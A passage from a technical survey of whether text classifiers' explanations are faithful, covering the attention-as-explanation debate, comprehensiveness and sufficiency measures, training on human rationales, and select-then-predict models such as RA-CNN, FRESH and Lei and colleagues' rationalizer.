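On the film reviews, attention agreed best with people and LIME agreed least, apart from the random ranking, but the order was reversed for comprehensiveness. On the trial reports, attention was far better than the other rankings at finding the words people had marked, yet removing the words it picked affected the prediction no more than removing random ones. Attention agreed best with people on five of the seven datasets, but gradients and LIME were more comprehensive than attention on all seven.

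These results support Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, with some caveats. The networks were LSTMs, which read a text word by word, rather than CNNs, and the one for film reviews received its word vectors from the transformer BERT. The network for trial reports also performed poorly, and DeYoung and colleagues observe that scores on these measures differ little between rankings when a model performs badly. LIME also has a built-in advantage, because it chooses words by deleting them and the test scores them the same way.

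### Texts unlike the training data

The main weakness of both measures is that they rely on the model's response to texts unlike those it was trained on. Deleting "superb" from "The acting is superb" leaves the network with "The acting is". Its confidence may fall because the evidence is gone, or because no review in the training data contained such a fragment. A comprehensiveness score cannot separate the two causes. The problem is worse for sufficiency, because a few scattered words resemble a real review even less than a review with a few words missing does.

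Comparison with random deletions helps because these also damage the text, though perhaps not equally. Removing the only adjective from a sentence can leave a stranger fragment than removing an article. Another remedy, which DeYoung and colleagues mention but did not use, is to retrain the model on texts with the same share of words removed. Its training would then include damaged texts, but the retrained model may rely on clues that the original did not use.

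Deleting whole sentences does less harm. In RA-CNN the remaining sentences keep their vectors, and a film review with one sentence missing still reads like a film review. Keeping only the rationale is more of a problem. In the invented trial report, the displayed sentence has a weight of 0.95, out of a total of 24.87 for all sentences. A document vector built from that sentence alone would probably be much smaller than any the last layer received in training.

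Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, avoided this kind of shrinkage by rescaling the remaining attention weights to add up to 1 again whenever they removed part of a text. RA-CNN's weights have no fixed total, so rescaling them would change the calculation being tested.

The shrinkage could affect what a bad sufficiency score means. Suppose ordinary sentences lower the margin by about 2.4 in every trial report. The last layer would have learned to use that amount as a threshold that evidence for a low risk has to exceed. The sentence about the computer contributes 1.90, which is below the threshold in a full report, but there is no threshold when the sentence stands alone. The score of 0.49 would then come partly from removing the threshold. It would still indicate that the sentence doesn't account for the rating, but it wouldn't show that the other 299 sentences contained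 evidence about this particular trial.

### The dispute over attention weights

AT-CNN is one of many networks that learn attention weights from labels alone, and researchers have often presented such weights as explanations. Jain and Wallace (2019) challenged this practice in *Attention is not Explanation*. Wallace had helped design RA-CNN, and they acknowledge in a footnote that he had presented supervised attention as a source of interpretability.

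Their main experiments used a BiLSTM, an LSTM that reads the text in both directions. They first checked whether the words with high attention weights also mattered by two other measures, gradients and the change in output when a single word is removed. They compared attention with gradients using a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and 0 when they are unrelated. On seven text classification datasets, the average correlation was between 0.08 and 0.47 for the BiLSTM, and between 0.65 and 0.81 for a simpler network that processes each word on its own before taking the weighted average.

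Jain and Wallace think the BiLSTM did worse because it combines information from different words. By the time it computes attention, the vector at the position of "waste" may contain information from the entire review, so a high weight there doesn't necessarily mean that the word "waste" was important.

In the second experiment, Jain and Wallace shuffled the attention weights among the words of each text without changing the rest of the network. For many texts the prediction barely changed, even when one word had originally received most of the weight. In the third experiment, they searched for attention weights that differed as much as possible from the original ones but moved the prediction by no more than 0.01, and they often found them. For one negative film review, the original weights emphasized "waste" and the alternative weights emphasized "was", with the same result. They conclude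 that presenting the original weights to a reader as the reason for the label is misleading.

One exception was detecting diabetes from hospital notes, where shuffling the weights changed many of the positive predictions, probably because a few words in the notes strongly indicated the diagnosis.

Jain and Wallace also tested convolutional encoders, which they describe as somewhere between the BiLSTM and the simpler network. They report those results in an online supplement and draw firm conclusions only about BiLSTMs. They suggest that convolutional networks may behave better "when designed with care".

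Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, replied with two arguments. First, a trained part of the network computes the attention weights, and the rest of the network learned to work with that part, so an experimenter can't replace the weights at will. Replacing them separately for each text doesn't show that any trained network would produce the replacements. Second, a decision can have more than one explanation. A typical film review in their data has 179 words, and the network combines 179 vectors into one score, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights give the same score.

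They then ran four tests of their own, all on LSTMs. None of the four used a convolutional encoder.

- They fixed all attention weights at the same value and retrained the network. On two sets of news articles this made almost no difference, and they argue that such datasets can't settle the question, because the network doesn't need attention there. On film reviews, the F1 score (an average of precision and recall) fell from 0.902 to 0.879.
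- They trained the same network from eight different random starting points to see how much the weights vary anyway. On short film-review sentences the weights were surprisingly stable. For patients without diabetes they varied so much that the differences found by Jain and Wallace looked less remarkable.
- They gave the LSTM's attention weights to a simpler network that processes every word separately. On film reviews it reached an F1 score of 0.905 with these weights, 0.888 when it learned its own, and 0.863 with equal weights.
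- They trained a second LSTM to match the first one's predictions with different attention weights. This succeeded, but the weights could not move as far from the original as in Jain and Wallace's experiment. They were also poor guides for the simpler network, which scored only 0.700 with them on film reviews.

The third test shows that the LSTM's attention weights contain information about which words matter for the task, but not that the LSTM itself used the words in that way. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this distinction and conclude that attention may well serve as a plausible explanation, but that anyone who wants the one faithful explanation should be cautious.

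Serrano and Smith's networks are closer to AT-CNN. Some compute attention weights over sentences with the same formulas as AT-CNN, and their last layer is linear. Some also use convolutional encoders inspired by Kim's network. The networks sorted questions by topic or predicted review ratings. Serrano and Smith removed the sentence with the highest weight, rescaled the remaining weights and checked whether the decision changed. In the vast majority of cases it did not. Their figures are for networks with recurrent encoders, which process text in sequence, but they say the other designs followed the same patterns.

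One reason they suggest is that several sentences may each be enough for the label. Rescaling makes such repetition especially hard to detect. Suppose a review has five sentences of praise, each with a margin of 3 on its own. In AT-CNN, the document's margin is 3, and deleting any one of the sentences would leave it at 3. In RA-CNN, if all five weights were 1, the deletion would lower the margin from 15 to 12. The decision would stay the same in both networks.

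Serrano and Smith also removed items one at a time until the decision changed. Going in order of attention weight usually took fewer removals than going in random order. But in 10 of the 16 networks with encoders, an order based on gradients took fewer removals than attention for more than half of the texts. They call attention a noisy guide to importance.

DeYoung and colleagues point to a further problem: a developer can make attention weights look acceptable without changing what the model relies on.

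*Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) adopts Wiegreffe and Pinter's side of this dispute, that attention offers an explanation rather than the only one. It uses attention to weight the sentences of a legal case, and supports the resulting explanations by checking how predictions change when the sentences with the most attention are removed.

### Which objections apply to RA-CNN

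Jain and Wallace's explanation for the BiLSTM's poor results doesn't apply to RA-CNN at the sentence level, because RA-CNN computes each sentence's vector from that sentence alone. In this respect it resembles the simpler network in their study, whose attention weights agreed much better with gradients. RA-CNN's filters do mix neighbouring words within a sentence, but the model doesn't weight individual words.

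Their objection that other weights could give the same prediction does apply. In the three-sentence film review, the weights are 0.05 for the sentence about the cruel general, 0.55 for the complaint about the plot and 0.98 for the praise, and the margin is 2.69. If the sentence about the general had a weight of 0.34 and the complaint a weight of 0, the margin would be 2.70. The probability would be practically the same, but a reader would get a different account of which sentences mattered. However, shuffling the weights can have a large effect. Swapping the weights of the sentence about the general and the praise would give a margin of −3.63 and change the label. Shuffling would matter much less in a review whose sentences all support the same label.

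Wiegreffe and Pinter's reply is stronger for RA-CNN than for the networks they studied. The sentence classifier learned from human marks that plot summary is neutral, so it would not give the sentence about the cruel general more weight than the complaint. Training RA-CNN would therefore not produce the alternative weights. This defence explains where the weights come from, but how much we can learn from them about the label still depends on the last layer.

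Training on human rationales also makes agreement between models' explanations weaker evidence that the explanations are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg describe an assumption behind many tests, that two models make the same predictions only if they reason in the same way. Under this assumption, researchers can reject an explanation method if it gives different explanations for two models that make the same predictions. AT-CNN could fail such a test if two training runs produced the same predictions but emphasized different sentences. RA-CNN would probably do better, because every training run uses the same human-marked sentences. But two RA-CNNs could display the same sentences even if one relied on the reviewer's opinions and the other on the director's name. Their explanations would agree because both models learned to weight sentences from the same human marks, whether or not they reached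 their decisions in the same way.

Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with equal weights roughly corresponds to the comparison between RA-CNN and Doc-CNN, although those two networks also have different filters. Their test with a simpler network would be easy to adapt by training a new network on document labels alone, with RA-CNN's final sentence weights held fixed. If the new network were more accurate than Doc-CNN, the weights would be useful in themselves. As with the LSTM, this would not show whether RA-CNN's own decisions depend on the highest-weighted sentences.

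### Training with and without human rationales

The tests so far examine models that have already been trained. To find out whether human rationales make explanations more faithful, researchers have to train a model with and without them, and measure plausibility and faithfulness separately. Few studies do this, and those described below used transformers.

The closest study is *REFER* (Ghasemi Madani and Minervini, 2023). One part of its model scores the words of a text and selects the highest-scoring ones as a rationale. Another part predicts the label, and the two are trained together. *REFER* used e-SNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs in which people highlighted the words that show whether the second sentence follows from the first, contradicts it, or does neither. For example, "A woman is smoking a cigarette" contradicts "A man in green pants and blue shirt pushing a cart".

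The table compares the model's results with and without training on explanations. "Agreement" is an F1 score for the overlap between the model's rationales and human ones.

| | Without | With |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 90.47 | 90.33 |
| Agreement with people | 0.254 | 0.792 |
| Comprehensiveness | 0.243 | 0.329 |
| Sufficiency | 0.205 | 0.059 |

Training with REFER's full objective improved both plausibility and faithfulness with almost no loss of accuracy. The objective adds a penalty for disagreeing with human rationales and two more for poor comprehensiveness and poor sufficiency, the two measures of faithfulness. A model trained to do well on those measures will usually score better on them, with or without human rationales. The table therefore shows that one model can do well on both plausibility and faithfulness, but it doesn't show what the human rationales contributed.

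In another experiment, Ghasemi Madani and Minervini varied the share of training examples with human rationales from 0.1 to 100 per cent. Agreement with people was about as high with half of the rationales as with all of them. Accuracy fell somewhat as the share grew. Faithfulness showed no clear relation to the amount of human data, which they attribute to faithfulness depending on the model's features rather than on what people provide.

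We would expect this result from Jacovi and Goldberg's argument, but it comes from one kind of model and has other possible explanations. For example, the penalties for poor comprehensiveness and sufficiency may already have raised faithfulness as far as they could, leaving little for human rationales to add. On a second dataset, of multiple-choice questions, the researchers varied the strength of the penalties and found a slight trade-off, in which settings with higher plausibility tended to have lower faithfulness.

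Ghasemi Madani and Minervini also compared correct and incorrect predictions. For correct ones, agreement with people was 0.80 and sufficiency was 0.05. For incorrect ones, agreement was still 0.70, but sufficiency had worsened to 0.16. They infer that the model doesn't rely strongly on its rationales when it makes a mistake. But comprehensiveness changed little, from 0.33 to 0.31, which suggests only that the rest of the text mattered more than usual, while the rationales still mattered. Either way, a user who saw a sensible rationale next to a wrong label would have little reason to suspect a mistake.

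Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, trained large language models on labels alone and measured whether the models' rationales became more like human ones. They obtained the rationales by prompting the model to identify important words and by calculating importance from gradients or attention.

On e-SNLI, training on labels raised the agreement between human rationales and the words picked out by one gradient method from 35 to 47 per cent for Llama 2 and from 41 to 45 per cent for Llama 3. Agreement did not improve for the words the models named when asked, and for Llama 3 it fell from 43 to 30 per cent. So a model's rationales can come to resemble human ones without training on human rationales, but whether they do may depend on how researchers extract them.

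Fayyaz and colleagues found that asking a model which words supported its decision sometimes gave a more plausible rationale than calculating which words mattered. Before any further training, the words that Llama 3 named in short medical biographies showed 60 per cent agreement with human rationales, compared with 46 per cent for the best calculated ranking. They also tested faithfulness by masking the selected words and checking whether the label changed. Across their experiments, the models' own selections were less faithful than the calculated ones.

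Fayyaz and colleagues also warn that this test works badly on inaccurate models. Some of these models give nearly the same answer to every question, so masking any words, important or not, doesn't change the answer. Some earlier studies had left out all the examples a model got wrong, which could be more than half of a dataset. Fayyaz and colleagues kept these examples and instead trained the models to be more accurate.

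A newer model did learn from human rationales, but it was not compared with a version trained without them. *Cross-Modal Rationale Transfer for Explainable Humanitarian Classification on Social Media* trained a transformer to sort posts about natural disasters, using words that three annotators had marked, and reports that performance drops by 51 per cent without the model's rationales. The final classifier sees only the selected words and parts of the image, so some dependence on them is built in. Training the same model without the annotators' marks and repeating the test would show what the marks added.

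### Whether anyone has tested RA-CNN

No published study appears to have directly tested whether RA-CNN's explanations are faithful. DeYoung and colleagues, who again included Wallace, cite both RA-CNN and the crowd-worker study of its explanations, but they did not evaluate RA-CNN. The results for LSTMs and transformers can't settle the question, because in those networks the vector for one part of a text can contain information from other sentences, while each of RA-CNN's sentence vectors depends on only one sentence.

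A test on film reviews would need little beyond the public program and data. For every review, including those the network labels wrongly, a researcher could calculate comprehensiveness and sufficiency for three sets of sentences: the three with the largest weights, the three with the largest contributions towards the chosen label, and three chosen at random. The random sentences would give a baseline, and the sentences with the largest contributions would give the best scores any three could achieve. If the highest-weighted sentences came close to those best scores, ranking by weight would do little harm.

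The best achievable score also helps show whether a short quotation could explain a decision faithfully. In the invented trial report, 299 ordinary sentences together produce the rating of high or unclear risk. If they all contribute equally, removing the three most influential lowers the network's confidence by less than 0.01, so no short quotation could explain that rating faithfully. Film reviews have only about 33 sentences each, so three sentences could plausibly account for much more of the decision, but nobody seems to have measured how much.

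## Whether human rationales contain what a classifier needs

Training on human rationales assumes that the passages people mark are the ones a classifier should use. If those passages don't contain enough to determine the label, a model that relied on them alone would make avoidable mistakes. Researchers can test whether the passages are sufficient by giving a model only the marked text.

### Classifying from the marked text alone

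Carton, Rathore and Tan (2020) ran this check on six datasets in *Evaluating and Characterizing Human Rationales*. They trained the encoder RoBERTa on full texts and tested it on both full texts and the marked words alone. They then trained it again on only the marked words and tested it on texts reduced in the same way.

| Dataset | Task | Text marked (per cent) | Marked text beats full text? |
|---|---|---|---|
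| WikiAttack | Is a Wikipedia comment a personal attack? | 19.1 | No |
| SST | Is a short film-review snippet favourable? | 34.6 | No |
| Film reviews | Is a whole review favourable? | 11.3 | Yes |
| MultiRC | Is an answer about a passage true? | 22.9 | Yes, even without retraining |
| FEVER | Does an encyclopedia article support a claim? | 24.0 | Yes |
| e-SNLI | Does one sentence follow from another? | 25.2 | Only after retraining |

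Carton and colleagues had expected classifiers to do better with full texts on every dataset, because full texts leave nothing out. Marked text probably did better on four datasets because it removes distractions. The result on film reviews supports the assumption on a dataset that RA-CNN used, that of Zaidan and colleagues. Length may explain part of this result, though. The reviews average 774 words, and RoBERTa can process only about 512 word pieces at a time, so the end of many reviews may have been cut off. The marked words average 82 per review, well under that limit.

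The e-SNLI result is less convincing because a model trained on the marked words could guess the label partly from how many words it received. Annotators marked nearly 40 per cent of the words when the second sentence followed from the first, but only 16 per cent when it neither followed from nor contradicted the first.

Human rationales can be incomplete. For the FEVER claim "1997 was the year No Way Out was released", the annotator's rationale left out the album's title, which readers need to understand the article's sentence "It was released on July 1, 1997". When the model was given only the rationale, its probability for its original label fell by 0.995. In a Wikipedia comment with two insults, the annotator marked only one, and removing it lowered the probability by just 0.001.

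In other examples the rationale is fine but the measurement is misleading. A person can tell from "sits" and "laying" that "A man sits on a couch" contradicts "The man is laying down on the couch", but the model's probability fell by 0.998 when it was given only the marked words. The harmless comment "makes sense. have a good one." contained no attack to mark, so its rationale was empty. Because the model labels even an empty text harmless, this rationale looked almost perfectly sufficient. Carton and colleagues correct for this by comparing each score with the score for an empty text. After the correction, the rationales for harmless comments were barely more informative than no text.

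### How much accuracy rationales add

In *What to Learn, and How*, Carton, Kanoria and Tan (2021) studied how much accuracy a model can gain by learning from rationales, using the encoder BERT on three of the same datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Model and input | MultiRC | FEVER | e-SNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 68.1 | 90.2 | 89.7 |
| The same BERT, human-marked text only | 73.9 | 89.4 | 73.9 |
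| Model that selects its own rationale, trained on human ones | 67.0 | 90.7 | 87.8 |
| Best modified version | 71.2 | 91.5 | 90.1 |

On MultiRC, the model's accuracy was almost six points higher when it was given the human rationale instead of the full text. It still answered wrongly from the rationale in 26 per cent of cases, and in about a quarter of those it would have been right with the full text. So for every 100 questions, the rationales corrected about 13 wrong answers and made about 7 correct answers wrong.

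A new text comes without a human rationale, so a model has to learn to find one. The usual method trains one part of the model to select the words people mark and another to predict the label from those words. It beat ordinary BERT only on FEVER. Modified versions gained 3.1, 1.3 and 0.4 points on the three datasets, though the 0.4-point gain is small enough to be due to chance. Carton and colleagues had also tried 72 combinations of settings on each of the first two datasets and 36 on the third, and picking the best of so many tends to exaggerate a gain.

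The three best versions all left the unselected text visible. They tagged each word as important or unimportant, and the rest of the model learned how to use the tags. Carton and colleagues acknowledge that this gives only a weak guarantee that the model uses the words tagged as important.

They also tested the MultiRC rationales by removing marked words or adding irrelevant ones. The rationales could lose about 40 per cent of their words before the full text became the better input, while adding the same number of irrelevant words did much less harm. On FEVER and e-SNLI, the model needed over 90 per cent of the marked words. Missing evidence is therefore usually worse than extra text. This supports RA-CNN's practice of treating a whole sentence as a rationale if a person marked any part of it, but it is a problem for the trial reports, where matching Cochrane's quotations missed many relevant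 sentences.

Carton and colleagues tried leaving out rationales that might mislead the model, training only on those from which BERT could predict the correct label. Accuracy fell by 0.2 points on MultiRC, 0.9 on FEVER and 1.3 on e-SNLI, perhaps because the model had fewer rationales to learn from.

### Cancer reports without the marked evidence

The pathology reports used by Metzner and colleagues show how well a model can do without the marked passages. The rationales came from quality control at cancer registries, where a program extracts diagnoses from reports and specialists review about 10 per cent of its output. When specialists disagreed about the site of the cancer, they entered the correct site and highlighted the evidence. The rationales therefore come only from reports that the program got wrong, and these may be unusually difficult. The rationales average 14 words, or about 4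 per cent of a report.

Metzner and colleagues trained versions of two models on the rationales alone, on reports with the rationales removed, and on full reports. They tested every version on full reports. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Training text | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Rationales only | 80.1 | 78.0 |
| Reports without rationales | 88.1 | 90.0 |
| Full reports | 88.5 | 90.0 |

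The models trained on rationales were at a disadvantage because they learned from short fragments but had to classify reports of about 550 words. The middle row is more informative. Removing everything the specialists had highlighted lowered the first model's score by 0.4 points and left the second's unchanged, so the rest of the report contains nearly all the information these models need. The highlighted text mattered more for rare cancers. Removing it lowered the two models' F1 scores by 0.014 and 0.018 when every site had equal weight.

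The rationales contributed little as extra training examples, and Metzner and colleagues tested whether selecting the better ones would help. They calculated how sufficient each rationale was for a model trained on full reports. The first model reached 88.8 per cent with all the rationales, 89.0 without the 2,503 least sufficient, and 88.8 with a stricter filter that removed 15,729. The second model reached 90.4 in all three cases. Adding labelled reports instead of rationales still worked better for both models.

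### What sufficiency measures

Sufficiency may be the wrong way to choose rationales. In *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens examined what sufficiency indicates about human rationales, using six datasets and four small transformers (BERT, ModernBERT, Pythia and GPT-Neo). The tasks included recognizing arguments, hate speech and names. They calculated sufficiency as usual, as the drop in a label's probability when the model sees only the rationale instead of the whole text, but they used the correct label rather than the one the model chose. In one snippet from a film review, the words "the greatest family-oriented" made the favourable label more probable than the whole snippet did, which gives a negative score.

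They compared this score with two ways of learning from rationales. In the first, a model learns to pick out the words people marked. In the second, a classifier learns the labels and is penalized when its last-layer attention weights disagree with the human marks. If a score near or below zero meant that a rationale was informative, such rationales should be easier to pick out and more useful in training.

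Kamp and colleagues found no reliable sign of either. They then compared the highest-scoring tenth of examples with the lowest-scoring tenth. In most comparisons the models labelled the high-scoring examples correctly more often, although a high score was supposed to indicate a poor rationale. They conclude that the score reflects how the surrounding text affects the prediction, and rename it "contextual impact".

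Part of this pattern follows from the formula. A score of 0.6 is possible only if the model gives the correct label a probability of at least 0.6 on the full text, and a score of −0.6 only if that probability is at most 0.4. Extreme scores therefore indicate how well the model classifies the full text, whatever the quality of the rationale. A score of zero is also ambiguous, because the model could give the correct label a probability of 0.9 on both the rationale and the full text, or 0.1 on both. Metzner and colleagues calculated sufficiency for the label the model predicted, so a rationale that led to the same wrong answer as the full report would have passed their filter.

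The benefit of the attention penalty depended on the task and the model. Kamp and colleagues tested 14 versions of the six datasets on four models, and the penalty raised the average F1 score in 27 of the 56 combinations. Only about ten of those gains were consistent across three training runs, five of them with BERT and none with GPT-Neo. For hate speech, rationales that included every word marked by any annotator mostly worked better than rationales limited to words marked by all of them. This agrees with the finding that omissions do more harm than additions.

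### Incomplete rationales and misleading explanations

When the marked passages lack information the task requires, a model can be accurate only by using unmarked text. If it then shows only the kind of passage people mark, its explanation omits part of what determined the label. Better training on the rationales can't fix this, because it only makes the model better at finding the same incomplete passages. Even complete rationales don't guarantee a faithful explanation, because a model may be able to reach the same accuracy from other text, as the cancer reports show.

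RA-CNN's assumption is reasonable for film reviews, where the marked words are usually enough, but much weaker for clinical trials. If a report omits who knew which treatment patients were receiving, a Cochrane reviewer may rate the risk of bias as unclear for that reason but have no sentence to quote, just as there was nothing to mark in the harmless comment. RA-CNN's published equations have no constant in the last layer, so a report without any sentences would get a margin of zero. The network can therefore rate this report correctly only if its ordinary sentences push the score towards "high or unclear". RobotReviewer would still highlight its top-ranked sentences, although the human rating was based on missing information.

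Defenders of the method can reply that rationales can help training even when they are incomplete. When labelled documents are scarce, even a partial rationale points to words the model might otherwise miss. RA-CNN's largest lead over AT-CNN was on the trial dataset with the fewest reports. The cancer study also offers some support. Adding rationales raised the second model's F1 score, with every site weighted equally, from 0.597 to 0.617, and adding reports raised it to 0.625. The first model gained only 0.004 from rationales, compared with 0.044 from reports.

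When Metzner and colleagues added only 100, 500 or 1,000 rationales for ten common cancer sites, overall performance generally fell. With 1,000 rationales, the first model's F1 score rose from 0.816 to 0.836 for prostate cancer but fell from 0.789 to 0.766 for stomach cancer. The models still had 87,252 labelled reports, so the experiment doesn't show how much rationales help when labels are scarce.

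Rationales may also help a model with texts unlike its training data. In Kamp and colleagues' test on recognizing arguments, the attention penalty raised BERT's F1 score by 14 per cent on new topics and by 1 per cent on familiar ones. The other three models didn't improve consistently on either. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, trained a transformer on the short film snippets and tested it on four other collections of reviews. With the attention penalty, its average F1 score rose from 91.0 to 93.1 on Zaidan and colleagues' film reviews, and by 0.2 to 0.7 points on the other three collections. It didn't improve on new film snippets. Much of the gain came from fewer training runs turning out badly.

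Ferreira and colleagues tested one possible explanation, that the model relied more on the words people consider important, and found that the words behind its decisions had hardly changed. They measured how well different rankings of the words matched the human marks, on a scale where 100 is perfect and a random order scores about 50. The penalty raised the score for attention weights from 35.6 to 78.6, making them more like human rationales. But when the researchers traced each word's influence through the whole network to the label, the score was 58.5 without the penalty and 58.4 with it.

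Developers still present such weights as explanations. *Aligning Attention with Human Rationales for Self-Explaining Hate Speech Detection* (2025) describes a classifier that learns its attention weights from human rationales, then displays the words with the most attention as its own rationale. If this classifier behaves like Ferreira and colleagues' model, users will see the words a person would have marked even when other words produced the label.

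Ferreira and colleagues also made the model depend more on the marked words by applying the penalty to attention combined across all layers and requiring the model to keep the disagreement low. The score for traced influence rose to 76.9, but the F1 score on film snippets fell from 94.4 to 91.1. On all four other collections, the model did worse than one trained without rationales.

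## Models that see only the selected text

In RA-CNN, many sentences with small weights can together outweigh the sentences the model displays. A select-then-predict model prevents this by using a selector to pick a rationale from the text and a classifier that receives only the selected words. The rest of the text can then affect the label only by affecting the selection.

### Learning to select without human rationales

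*Rationalizing Neural Predictions* (Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola, 2016) introduced the model that most later work started from. Unlike RA-CNN, which appeared the same year, this model is trained without human rationales. It learns from beer reviews and their star ratings which words are enough to predict the rating.

The selector reads the review in both directions and gives each word a probability of being selected. The program then draws a selection, in which every word is either in or out, and the classifier predicts the rating from the selected words on a scale from 0 to 1. Training tries to minimize

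cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ × (selected words) + λ₂ × (switches)

A switch is a point where a selected word stands next to an unselected one. The first penalty keeps the rationale short, and the second favours phrases over scattered words. With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are within the range that Lei and colleagues used, a six-word phrase from the middle of a review has two switches and a total penalty of 0.003. Six scattered words have twelve switches and a total penalty of 0.009. The difference of 0.006 equals the squared error of a prediction that is wrong by about 0.4 stars out of five, so scattering the words is worthwhile only if it reduces the squared error by more than that.

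This model is hard to train. Ordinary training calculates how a small change in each number would change the loss, but a word is either selected or not, so its selection can't change slightly. Averaging over all possible selections is also impractical, since a review of average length (145 words) has more than 10⁴³ of them. Lei and colleagues instead draw a few selections for each review, calculate their losses, and adjust the selector to make those with high loss less probable. With so few samples, the adjustments depend heavily on chance.

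The two parts can also hinder each other's training. The selector first picks words almost at random, and if the classifier adapts to these poor selections too quickly, better selections may no longer reduce the loss. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) studies this problem. Researchers still train the two parts together, as in *Boosting Explainability through Selective Rationalization in Pre-trained Language Models* (2025). The classifier can be almost any network, and in *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) it is a CNN with Kim's architecture.

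Lei and colleagues tested their selections on about 1,000 reviews in which people had marked what each sentence was about. The table gives the percentage of each method's selected words that came from a sentence on the right topic, when the method selected 7 to 14 per cent of the text.

| Method | Appearance | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3 | 21.6 | 24.9 |
| Attention | 80.6 | 88.4 | 65.3 |
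| Selector and classifier | 96.3 | 95.1 | 80.2 |

These are good results for a model that never saw the marks, but the marks identify a sentence's topic, not the words that justify the rating. Lei and colleagues also had to select training reviews in which the ratings for different qualities differed more than usual. A beer's ratings tend to rise and fall together, so a remark about taste can help predict the rating for smell.

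### Training the classifier separately

In *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) avoided joint training with a method called FRESH. The group included both sides of the dispute over attention, with Jain and Wallace on one side and Wiegreffe and Pinter on the other. FRESH first trains a transformer such as BERT on full texts and scores each word by attention or gradients. It then keeps a fixed share of each text, either the highest-scoring words or the single passage with the highest total score, and trains a new classifier on the kept text alone.

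The scores may come from any method, even an unfaithful one, because the first network doesn't produce the final label. If the scores are poor, the new classifier receives less useful text and makes more mistakes, but it still can't use anything outside that text.

The table compares F1 scores for the best version of each method. Jain and colleagues rebuilt Lei and colleagues' model with the same kind of transformer.

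| Dataset | Text kept (per cent) | Full text | Lei and colleagues | FRESH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short film-review sentences | 20 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| News articles by topic | 20 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Clinical trial abstracts | 10 | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.68 |
| Film reviews | 30 | 0.95 | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| MultiRC | 20 | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.67 |

FRESH loses only a point on the film reviews that RA-CNN also used, but nine points on single sentences, where a fifth of the text is three or four words. Its scores also vary much less than the joint model's. Across five training runs on those sentences, FRESH scored between 0.80 and 0.82, while the joint model scored between 0.47 and 0.84.

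Jain and colleagues also added human rationales to the selector's training. This helped FRESH slightly and the joint model considerably on the trial abstracts, but it helped neither on MultiRC.

In a user study, crowd workers replaced the classifier and labeled texts after seeing only the rationale. Three workers labeled each of 100 texts per dataset. The table shows how often their majority answer was correct.

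| Rationale | Film reviews | MultiRC |
|---|---|---|
| Marked by people | 0.99 | 0.87 |
| FRESH, one passage | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| FRESH, separate words | 0.87 | 0.65 |
| Lei and colleagues, one passage | 0.88 | 0.57 |
| Lei and colleagues, separate words | 0.84 | 0.66 |
| Random passage | 0.84 | 0.65 |
| Random words | 0.65 | 0.58 |

Jain and colleagues conclude that FRESH's rationales are reasonably plausible. That seems fair for film reviews, although workers who saw only a random passage of the same length still labelled 84 per cent of them correctly. On MultiRC, workers labelled only four more texts in 100 correctly with FRESH's best rationales than with random passages. They also found single passages easier to read than separate words.

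### Classifying from one sentence

The model in *Why do you think that?* (Glockner, Habernal and Gurevych, 2020) is the closest counterpart to RA-CNN with a stronger guarantee of faithfulness. Like RA-CNN, it works with whole sentences and can learn from human rationales, but it predicts the label from a single sentence.

The model runs BERT on each sentence separately and scores every label. The highest score determines the sentence's label and serves as its confidence. The model then gives the document the label of the sentence with the highest confidence. Since the same scores determine both the sentence and the label, there is no separate selector.

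During training, the model predicts a label from each sentence separately, and softmax turns its confidence about each sentence into a weight on that sentence's error. The model can reduce the total error by becoming less confident about sentences that lead to wrong labels, but it can't ignore every sentence, because the weights add up to 1. This can be trained with ordinary gradient descent, without random sampling. An additional penalty trains the model to be confident about the sentences that humans marked as rationales and unsure about the others.

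| Accuracy (per cent) | FEVER | MultiRC | Film reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, full text | 90.2 | 67.7 | 90.1 |
| One sentence, labels only | 90.1 | 66.8 | 60.6 |
| One sentence, with human rationales | 90.7 | 69.1 | 85.8 |

Human rationales raised accuracy on film reviews by 25 points. Glockner and colleagues explain that reviews discuss both strengths and weaknesses. One unfavourable review contains four sentences of praise before the words "but the film ultimately fails". A model trained only on labels must either treat that praise as evidence for an unfavourable label or become less confident about praise in general, and both make favourable reviews harder to recognize. Human rationales show the model which sentence gives the reviewer's overall judgment.

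On MultiRC, human rationales mostly changed which sentence the model displayed. When the best models correctly labelled an answer false, the displayed sentence was one that people had marked in 80 per cent of cases, up from 36 per cent. But the label hardly depended on those sentences. When Glockner and colleagues deleted every marked sentence from the passages, ordinary BERT still recognized 82 per cent of the false answers, apparently because nothing in the remaining text confirmed them. The single-sentence model does calculate "false" from the sentence it displays, so its explanation is faithful in that sense. A reader could still mistake the sentence for evidence against the answer, when almost any sentence that didn't confirm the answer would have given the same label.

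Glockner and colleagues think rationales learned without human marks are more trustworthy, because the model selects them only for their usefulness. Their film results show how much accuracy a model can lose when it learns rationales this way.

### How a selector can pass on the label

A selector that reads the full text could predict the label and encode it in its choice of words. Zheng, Booth and colleagues (2021) give an extreme example in *The Irrationality of Neural Rationale Models*. Their selector uses an ordinary classifier trained on full reviews. It picks the first word of a review if the classifier labels the review favourable, and the first two words if unfavourable. A second classifier that receives only the selected words can copy the label by counting them. Its decision depends entirely on those words, but they don't explain why the review was labelled favourable or unfavourable.

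Users would soon notice that trick, so Zheng and colleagues describe a version in which the selector picks the three most positive or three most negative words, depending on the hidden label. The rationale then looks sensible even if the hidden classifier relied on something else.

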